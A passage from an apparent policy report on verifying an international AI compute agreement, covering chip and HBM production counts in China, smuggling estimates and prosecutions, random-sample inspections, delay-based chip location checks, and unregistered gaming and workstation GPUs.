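MIRI adds that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Packaging may spread to more plants sooner than chip fabrication does. TrendForce reports that Intel is preparing to produce its rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, in high volume for customers in 2027. Inspectors can monitor an additional plant if its owner gives them access.

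Counting errors at these few plants could still hide a lot of computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. If inspectors lost track of 4 percent of Nvidia's output, they would miss more computing power than Huawei is expected to produce that year. A Chinese government worried about American cheating would therefore have good reason to insist on a precise count at TSMC and its packaging plants, wherever China's own chips were made.

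### What China makes

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, who expected 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025. For 2026 it estimated 1.5 million, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations, and it broke that total down by the source of the chips' memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
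|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Phone-type memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

A verifier who counted HBM only at Chinese memory plants would have accounted for 240,000 of these chips, or 16 percent. The figures for smuggled memory are the weakest. Epoch AI estimated them from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and an assumed price per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

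The same numbers can be used to roughly test memory accounting. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT's HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026, and that without more foreign HBM Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to that forecast, but its total is much higher. Chips with phone-type memory account for more than half of the difference, and stockpiled or smuggled memory for the rest. So if a maker can redesign its product, a forecast can be roughly right about the supply of a scarce part and still badly wrong about how many products will be made.

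The supply of logic dies does not limit Huawei's AI chip production. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and denser chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, which they call conservative. At six chips per wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would be enough for 4.3 million 910Cs a year. SMIC also has to make phone chips and serve other designers, including Cambricon, which was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Because SMIC has so much spare capacity, inspectors could learn little from its wafer count alone about how many AI chips China could finish.

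How much HBM China makes is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that CXMT has three working fabs for ordinary memory, each with a capacity of around 100,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI uses a forecast that 30,000 wafers a month would go to HBM by the end of the year. But Tom's Hardware reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei does not say who makes the HBM it designs. The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's table would need at least 960,000 stacks. Either CXMT and XMC made them, Huawei got them somewhere else, or Huawei built fewer chips, and a verifier would want to know which before accepting any Chinese declaration.

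*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that CXMT was about to start producing HBM3E, a newer type of HBM, although only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked. The yield problem therefore also arises one step earlier, at the memory plant. A plant that declared a yield of 20 percent and achieved 30 would have 50 percent more stacks than its books showed. In China, the two balances are not independent, because one government could arrange for the fab and the memory maker to make matching false declarations. The stacks may also change hands before they are complete, because Chinese packaging firms are building capacity to do the stacking for CXMT.

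China's share of world output is small today but may grow. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Epoch AI puts the figure for 2030 at 12 to 18 million, on optimistic assumptions about memory. An agreement that left out Chinese fabs would therefore become much weaker towards the end of the decade.

### Dies and memory from abroad

Much of Huawei's output so far has depended on parts it obtained before controls tightened, or in spite of them. TSMC unknowingly made Ascend dies for shell companies working for Huawei. CSIS, citing government officials, puts the number of dies at more than 2 million, and Patel and colleagues put it at more than 2.9 million. At two dies per chip and 75 percent packaging yield, these would be enough for 750,000 and nearly 1.1 million 910Cs, respectively. The estimates differ by about 200,000 H100-equivalents, even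 though they cover a single illegal supply line that several investigators have studied.

Chinese firms bought most of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while it was still legal to do so. They accumulated 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, according to Patel and colleagues. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced that it would restrict such sales, with full compliance due on 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates, enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 650,000 after packaging losses.

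Epoch AI estimates that this stockpile will run out in 2026, so if an agreement were signed now, most of the stockpile would already be in finished chips, which belong in the opening inventory. But public negotiations would give buyers much more than four weeks' notice. To avoid another rush, the parties could stop deliveries of HBM and unpackaged dies on the day they announce talks, or at least have sellers record every delivery from then on.

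### When inspectors are kept out

If a fab's location is known but its owner refuses inspection, other governments can estimate its output only roughly, as Epoch AI does for Huawei. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for 2026 is 6 percent of Nvidia's output, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is 500,000 more than its central estimate. Without inspections, the verifier has to treat the whole upper estimate as possible hidden compute. At the central estimate, Huawei would make 1,300 H100-equivalents in about 13 hours.

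Koopmanschap and Barten propose a halt in production as a last resort, but this is hard to apply at SMIC because only the Chinese government could order it without the use of force. The refusal is at least visible, so the other parties can respond before many chips are finished, by withholding machines, spare parts and memory or by suspending their own obligations.

The material balance is meant to catch a fab that **admits inspectors but under-reports**. Inspectors can also compare the yields of products made on the same line. Defects are scattered more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially with area. If a phone die of 137 square millimeters has a yield of 70 percent, an Ascend 910C die of about 666 square millimeters should have a yield of about 18 percent. For the larger die to reach 40 percent, the phone die would have to reach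 about 83 percent. CSIS's sources put the yield of SMIC's phone chips at 50 to 70 percent, which fits a yield of 20 percent for AI dies much better than 40 percent.

This comparison can catch a large lie but not a small one. If the phone yield were 72 percent instead of 70, the expected yield of the AI die would rise from 18 to 20 percent, and the earlier example showed how many chips a manufacturer can hide by misstating yield by a single point. For a more precise check, inspectors need to examine the scrap. They also need to know which buildings to inspect. SMIC aimed to process 50,000 wafers a month on its 7-nanometer process by the end of 2025, but its earlier statements implied room for only about 42,500 at the Shanghai plant known for that work. CSIS couldn't tell whether SMIC had fitted more machines into that plant or had moved some of the production to the plant next door, which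 officially makes older chips.

### Could a secret fab make AI chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret fab to be easier to find than the data center it supplies. They also argue that no secret fab can make frontier AI chips today, because a plant capable of making them would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. They expect this to hold for some years.

The argument is convincing for a new plant making chips like Nvidia's. The builder would need EUV machines, which ASML has never shipped to China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made ones are unlikely before 2030. Such a project is also hard to keep secret. Huawei's work on EUV machines is so sensitive that staff are reportedly cut off from friends and family. Yet an investor quoted by CSIS says anyone can find the Shenzhen site on Google Earth and that thousands of people work there.

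But an evader doesn't need frontier chips. SMIC makes its AI dies with an older generation of lithography machines, and as of September 2025 ASML could still sell Chinese fabs some machines capable of 7-nanometer work. The evader doesn't need many wafers either. At the yields in the earlier example, 1,300 H100-equivalents a year would take only about 30 wafers a month. A small line would probably have worse yields, since its engineers would have fewer wafers to learn from, but even at 5 percent instead of 20 it would need only about 120 a month. The evader could also avoid needing a secret HBM plant by pairing the dies with phone memory.

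Even a fab making thirty wafers a month needs nearly every type of machine found in a large fab, along with a clean room and experienced engineers, while a site with 1,300 H100s needs about 1.3 megawatts and some servers. Koopmanschap and Barten are therefore probably right that a secret fab in its own building would be easier to find than the data center using its chips.

The most likely place for a secret line is inside a known chip plant, where a clean room, chemical deliveries and engineers would not raise suspicion. According to CSIS, two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers that they would use certain equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nanometers. In late 2024 and early 2025, machines from both firms and from a Huawei fab in Dongguan went to SMIC's 7-nanometer plant. Satellite images of the plants would have shown nothing unusual, and inspectors who visited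 only the declared AI chip plants would also have missed the transfers.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, and this case shows why. Lithography machines are a good place to start, because they are large, few companies make them, and the makers know where they delivered them. But a register of machines would need its own opening inventory. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on fab equipment in 2024, and Patel and colleagues think buyers may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported equipment to Huawei's network of fabs. Inspectors would have to find those machines, including any still in their crates, and then visit every plant with a set of machines capable of 7-nanometer production, whatever the owner says the plant makes.

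## Keeping registered chips in place: smuggling and location checks

The owner of a registered chip can still sell it, ship it abroad or replace it with a dummy. American export controls give some idea of how often this happens without systematic checks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese buyers who want the banned models depend on dealers who divert chips sold to other countries.

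### How many chips leak under export controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with the 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million cited earlier. The median is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The paper combines two estimates of the same flow, one from where the chips leave legal trade and one from where they go on sale.

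| | Leaving legal trade | On sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Indictments and news reports of diverted or missing chips, about 282,000 H100-equivalents | Reports on the number of dealers and the size of their sales |
| Adjustments | Down for false allegations and chips that never arrived, up for undetected cases | Up for chips that bypass the dealers |
| Median | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90 percent range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

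The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent is detected, with 25 percent as the middle guess, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the estimate would fall substantially if either proved unfounded.

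*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's median for the same year is close, at 169,000 chips, but the two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers largely from the CNAS model. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable.

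### Dummy servers and missing chips

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro, a Californian server maker. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company in March 2026 with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. They charged two other men in the same case. According to Epoch AI, the indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. The front company allegedly had no room to store or use most of what it ordered.

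The defendants also had to get past an inspection. According to the indictment, as recounted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), they set up non-working replicas of the servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspectors were there. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

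If the allegations are true, the inspectors had a list of serial numbers and still failed to notice that the chips were gone. The delay of about ten months between the servers' arrival and the indictment is just as serious for a treaty. At the average price in the case, the $510 million worth of servers would hold about 29,000 H100-equivalents. A single owner who ran them all at 40 percent use for those ten months could have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 300 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

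The evidence is firmer for smaller cases. Epoch AI cites a plea deal by a company called Hao Global for its figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In Texas, investigators broke up a suspected ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

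The other large case, involving the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed, came to light through a comparison of two totals. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of only 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as an alleged diversion but acknowledges that possibly none of them went to China. American authorities are conducting a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

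### Would a treaty leak as much?

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 alone is 480,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.4 percent of a stock of 20.2 million. In the hypothetical agreement used earlier to find the binding layer, owners divert 0.1 percent of registered chips a year. At 2.4 percent, diverted chips would outnumber the 300,000 missing from that agreement's opening inventory within eight months and would be the largest source of hidden compute from then on.

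Smuggling would probably fall under a treaty. Most Chinese buyers of smuggled chips are companies that can't buy the same models legally. If a treaty let them buy registered chips, only buyers who needed secrecy would still pay a smuggler. Epoch AI also notes that selling restricted chips is legal inside China, which is why reporters could find nearly a hundred shops offering them. A government that had signed a treaty would outlaw these sales, and could then close the shops and question their suppliers.

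The US has also spent little on enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for export controls, had $55 million a year for enforcement, while CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. Governments that took a treaty seriously would presumably spend more on enforcing it.

None of these measures help if the buyer is the government itself, which might close the shops selling smuggled chips but keep buying from their best supplier. The figures for China roughly indicate how many chips a large country can obtain through private middlemen while its authorities ignore the trade. A state that took part could also provide official cover and military transport. Exporting countries and the countries the chips pass through would then have to stop them. C4ADS found that restricted chips still reach China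 through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities, so an agreement between only the United States and China would leave out Singapore and Malaysia, where much of the checking has to happen.

### Checking a random sample

The older way to keep chips in place is to send inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a visit could work. The owner submits a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the people who will receive the inspectors. The inspectors then pick chips at random from the list and ask to see them. Because a serial number sticker is easy to forge, they should also switch on some of the chips and have each one prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

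The number of chips to check follows from a short formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

> Checks needed = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − share missing)

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, each random check has a 99 percent chance of picking one that is still there. The chance that 299 checks all miss the loss is just under 5 percent, so 299 checks give 95 percent confidence of detecting it. When the missing share is small, dividing three by that share gives almost the same number of checks. The last column below assumes that half of the missing chips' replacements would fool an inspector.

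| Share of chips missing | Checks for 95 percent confidence | Checks if half the dummies pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | About 300 | About 600 |
| 0.1 percent | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |
| 0.01 percent | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

For a given share of missing chips, the total number of chips hardly affects how many checks are needed, unless the sample is a large part of that total. An evader also gains nothing by taking a few chips from each of many sites if inspectors sample from the whole register. If a country has 2 million registered chips, each counted as one H100-equivalent, and the verifier can tolerate 1,300 missing ones, about 4,600 checks would be enough. A modest team of inspectors could manage that many. No number of checks would help, though, if every dummy chip passed inspection.

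Sampling works badly against very small losses. Rahman's smallest secret network used 32 chips, and detecting the loss of 32 chips out of 2 million would take about 179,000 checks. Sampling is also slow. Inspectors who check ten random chips a day would need ten days on average to find the first missing chip if 1 percent were missing, and 100 days if 0.1 percent were. By comparison, a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization can pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 70 hours.

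Seals and cameras can monitor chips between inspectors' visits. A seal is a closure that nobody can open and restore without leaving a trace, so inspectors who find it intact on a rack don't have to count the chips behind it again. Technicians need to open racks for repairs, but perhaps not often. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would need about one replacement a week, and a camera could record each one.

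An evader could send the verifier synthetic camera footage of full racks. To counter this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and adding laser scanners that register movement around the racks. Where fixed cameras are impossible, a staff member can carry a camera through the building while an inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a certain server. Avellar and Grunewald rate both fixed cameras and video tours as moderately effective, and in-person visits as highly effective.

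They also propose having owners send in chips for inspection rather than inspecting them on site. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Under a treaty, the destination could be the verifier's local office. The burden would be small, because data centers already swap out failed chips. A smuggler might be able to bring a chip back before the deadline, since a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours. But he would have to do so for every request and get the chip past customs officers in two countries.

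### What a timed reply proves

The newer way is to have the chip report from where it is. Satellite positioning won't do for this, since the signals may not reach the inside of a data center and anyone can fake them with equipment costing about $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. IAPS prefers to measure delay:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
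2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other landmarks repeat the test, and the chip has to lie where all the resulting circles overlap.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

> Greatest possible distance = ½ × reply time × signal speed

Light in a glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in southern China, more than 1,500 kilometers away, would need at least 15 milliseconds to answer over fiber.

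*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a machine's operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive in less than the true travel time. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't establish where the chip is, since it may be far away or just on a bad connection. Any rule has to require the owner to produce a fast reply and treat failure to do so as grounds for a visit.

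In practice the circles are wide, and IAPS puts their precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the method and on how many landmarks are nearby. The experiments in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one rented chip to within 79 kilometers in a region with many landmarks, and another to within 298 kilometers where the nearest usable landmark was farther away. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that experts expect early versions to be precise to a few hundred miles, and warn of ambiguity near borders.

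A location check with a precision of 79 kilometers may be good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in, but verifying a treaty requires knowing which building. A state that moved 10,000 chips from a declared data center to a bunker 30 kilometers away would pass such a check. A landmark inside the data center would improve the precision, but a variation of 0.1 milliseconds in the chip's own processing time would still leave an uncertainty of 10 kilometers. Remote checks can show that a state hasn't moved chips out of the region, but inspectors would have to use seals to show that the chips haven't left the site.

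The verifier also has to trade precision against security when choosing what signal speed to assume. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a verifier might assume that signals cover only 100 kilometers per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip would then put the chip within 500 kilometers. But IAPS warns that an evader could use dark fiber, spare cable outside the public network, where signals travel at close to full speed. The chip could then be up to 1,000 kilometers away. Assuming full speed from the start prevents this evasion but doubles the radius for honest owners.

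### Why everything rests on the key

A correct reply proves only that a device with the chip's key is near the landmark. If an evader extracts the key, a cheap computer in the old rack can answer while the chip is used elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia didn't design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might read the key with an ion beam or a laser microscope.

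Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by tiny physical differences from manufacturing instead. Many parts of the processor try to increase a shared counter at once, and these differences make the order in which they reach it vary from chip to chip. Before sale, the verifier records the pattern each chip produces for many starting numbers. Later it sends one of those numbers and compares the result, so an evader can't just replay an old answer. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time.

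However, the method is far from usable for locating chips. A run takes about 2.9 seconds, so speeding it up by 1 percent would give an evader 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip about 2,900 kilometers without a visible delay. Tee and Happel acknowledge the timing problem in general terms. They also haven't shown that the patterns stay the same as a chip ages or changes temperature, or that they remain distinct among millions of chips instead of 24.

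For now, keys can be combined with inspection. Every chip has its own key, so an evader moving 1,300 chips would have to extract 1,300 keys, presumably without ruining the chips, and leave a decoy for each. Remote checks would miss the decoys, but the sample of 4,600 chips in the earlier example would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, which inspectors would have to open the server to find. Remote checks can cover all 2 million chips every day, however, so they are much better than sampling at detecting the loss of 32 chips.

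The rival governments also have to trust whoever issues the keys and runs the landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald note that someone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements directly. They expect chip companies such as Nvidia to operate the network, but China would be very unlikely to accept an American company's word on where American chips are. A treaty would probably need landmarks that both sides can inspect and a way to ensure that no manufacturer keeps copies of the keys.

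### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

The technology exists in an early form. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. These trials have shown that the method works when the owner cooperates, but they are much weaker evidence that it would work against an owner with a laboratory and a reason to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for developing the built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, small sums for an industry this size.

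Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers to monitor their own chips. On 30 November 2026, it announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States must use the tool so that export officials can audit each chip's location and authenticity, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the company was expected to produce every six days in 2026. Earlier that year, Tang and Tran noted that the location feature seemed to work only on Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips.

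The program helps an honest owner prove where its chips are. It sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't find smuggled stock by itself, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that it had shipped the servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia late the previous year. Gigabyte's records could identify the first buyer, but only after someone had found the servers.

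Congress may soon go further by passing the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

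The industry's main objection has weakened. In March, the chipmakers' association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

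As a model for a treaty, the act has large gaps. It would accept site inspections or sworn statements by companies in place of signals from the chip, so an exporter might comply through paperwork alone. It applies only to chips that leave the United States, so China would learn nothing from it about those that stay. It also does not give anyone the power to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which an advanced processor would have to confirm that it has a valid license before it could connect.

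### Chips that can't answer or were never listed

A chip can't reply to a landmark while it is in a crate, so Avellar and Grunewald consider remote checks of limited use during shipping and storage, which is when many diversions happen. At the recent rate of sales growth, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents may be in shipping or storage at any moment. The seller could record each chip's key before shipment and set a date by which the chip must first answer from its declared site. Seals on the crates would show whether anyone had opened them in transit.

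Chips also stop responding after installation. If owners replaced 0.45 percent of 20.2 million chips each year, about 250 a day would stop responding permanently, and power cuts and network faults would cut off many more for a few hours. Someone who stole four a day would collect about 1,460 in a year without adding much to the daily total. To catch this, the verifier would have to see each chip that stayed unresponsive, or its remains, within a few days. Tang and Tran therefore see location checks as a way to decide where to look first, with unresponsive chips near the top of the list.

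Some owners will have legitimate reasons not to let their chips answer location checks. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive computers off outside networks, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let a foreign server exchange messages with them. Inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras and visits at these sites, which will also be the hardest for them to enter. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data center capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times, and every chip there could pass a location check.

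A landmark can check a chip's location only if someone has recorded the chip's key. If the seller registered a chip before it was smuggled, its failure to respond will eventually reveal that it is missing. Location checks can't detect chips that an owner withheld from the opening inventory or that a factory never reported, because those chips aren't in the registry.

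## Gaming GPUs and older accelerators outside the register

An agreement has to define AI chips before a verifier can count them. Scher and Thiergart adopt the criteria of the US export controls and warn that officials have already had to revise those criteria. Any definition leaves out some hardware that can train models, such as gaming cards, workstation cards and old data-center chips. One owner rarely has enough of this hardware to matter, but some do.

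### Where the US rules draw the line

The export controls combine a chip's speed, its speed per unit of area and the market it is meant for. They measure speed as *total processing performance* (TPP):

> TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. *Performance density* is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters. Limiting it stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling smaller, equally efficient chips that customers can combine. This structure dates from October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the first version with simpler categories.

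The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) puts a data-center chip in the top category if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips for fewer destinations. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, whatever their density. A 750-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 4,700 has a density of about 6.3, so it would be exempt as a gaming chip but controlled if its maker sold it for data centers.

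The main limit, a TPP of 4,800, equals about 0.3 H100s. Nvidia's A100 is just above it, with a TPP of 4,992. The older V100, from 2017, is well below it, with a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of about 2.5.

Companies design products to fit under such limits. PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* describes a weakened version of the RTX 4090 gaming card that Nvidia apparently built for this purpose, and quotes an American official threatening to control any such redesign "the very next day". The limits can also cover too many chips. CSET's *A Growing Yard* says ordinary server processors have begun to exceed them because designers are improving those processors for AI work.

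An agreement could not simply follow the American limits as they change. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A register that started at those figures would leave out every H100. Export controls are meant to preserve a lead, so their limits can rise as the best chips improve, whereas a treaty's limits would have to fall. American rules also vary by destination, while a register needs one definition for every party. In 2026 the government added licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

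### How much of this hardware is usable

Exempt hardware together has a lot of computing power in theory. If makers ship 30 million graphics cards for home computers each year, and the cards average a tenth of an H100's speed, each year's sales add 3 million H100-equivalents. Allowing for slower cards in earlier years, five years of sales would total about 10 million H100-equivalents, half as much as all the AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

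Workstation cards are fewer but faster. A source in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of its new RTX PRO 5500 in 2027. At 0.3 H100s each, roughly the most the main speed limit allows, that many cards would add 900,000 H100-equivalents.

Older accelerators provide much less computing power than gaming GPUs because the industry was small when they were new. If sales of computing power had always grown 2.5-fold a year, chips more than six years old would make up 0.4 percent of all the computing power ever sold, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Perhaps half of these chips still work.

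The table reduces each total to the amount one actor could use for training. The reductions are rough assumptions, guided where possible by Rahman's simulator.

| H100-equivalents | Workstation cards | Old accelerators | Home gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power | 900,000 | 40,000 | 10 million |
| After memory limits | 720,000 | 40,000 | 1 million |
| After slow links | 360,000 | 32,000 | 150,000 |
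| After limits on running time | 360,000 | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| Share that one actor gathers | One third | One eighth | 1 percent |
| Usable by one actor | 120,000 | 4,000 | 500 |

**Memory** severely limits what home computers can train. In Rahman's configurations, training takes about 14 bytes of memory per parameter, so Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes, has room for a model of about 2.3 billion parameters. An evader would have to train that model on about 70 trillion words or word fragments to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well over 1,000 times the efficient amount and probably more than anyone has collected. Rahman estimates that training on 51 times the efficient amount already wastes almost four-fifths of the computation. The table assumes a loss of nine-tenths for home cards. It assumes a loss of only a fifth for cards in a server room, where the owner can divide one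 model among many cards.

**Slow links** also limit home computers most. Rahman's efficiency factor for distributed training falls to about 0.15 in the least efficient network simulated, and the table uses that figure even though home computers would far outnumber the sites in the simulation. Hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs an evader $31 million with connections of 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. Workstation cards in one building can use fast local cables, but they lack the direct links that connect data-center chips, so the table assumes they lose half their speed.

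**Power** use makes exempt hardware more expensive to run, but not slower. Three top gaming cards do roughly the work of one H100 and can draw 1.7 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100. Volunteers pay for this electricity and use their computers for other things, so the assumption in the table is that their cards are available a third of the time.

The difficulty of gathering the hardware makes the biggest difference. It cuts the total for home cards a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for memory, and gathering even 1 percent of them means persuading the owners of 1.5 million cards to take part. A bulk buyer of workstation cards avoids most of this loss. Workstation cards could therefore give one actor 240 times as much usable computing power as home cards, even though they have less than a tenth as much on paper. If the estimate for workstation cards were ten times too high, the actor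 would still have 12,000 H100-equivalents, far more than the earlier tolerance of 1,300.

### Bulk purchases and internet training so far

Chinese technology companies bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. At 0.3 H100s each, that is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce that year. The companies bought the cards openly, and chose them because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand and Nvidia's software is easier for them to use than Huawei's.

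These purchases show how quickly a large country can gather exempt cards, but not that the cards are good for training. The companies use them mainly for simpler tasks, such as reading a user's prompt before a model answers. They want the RTX PRO 5500 mostly to run finished models, according to The Indian Express. Orders for that card are a poor guide to how many China will get. Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million, twice the number Nvidia could make, and one source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested. Buyers who expect so little may order more than they want.

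IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* cites reports that Chinese workshops add memory to gaming cards or rebuild them to fit data-center servers. IAPS judged that a determined buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years, enough to repeat the training of GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the best developers. After the paper was published, Chinese companies bought 1 million cards in a single year, though that figure includes workstation cards.

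The cards have lost much of their price advantage, however. IAPS estimated that top gaming cards offered three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar as data-center chips. The RTX 5090 lists at $1,999, but Tom's Hardware found it only at resellers, for at least $7,199. At 0.3 H100s per card, that is about $24,000 per H100-equivalent, close to the $25,000 that Rahman assumes for an H100. The price of another favored card, the discontinued RTX Pro 6000D, has reportedly doubled in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. An evader would now choose such cards for being unregistered rather than for their price.

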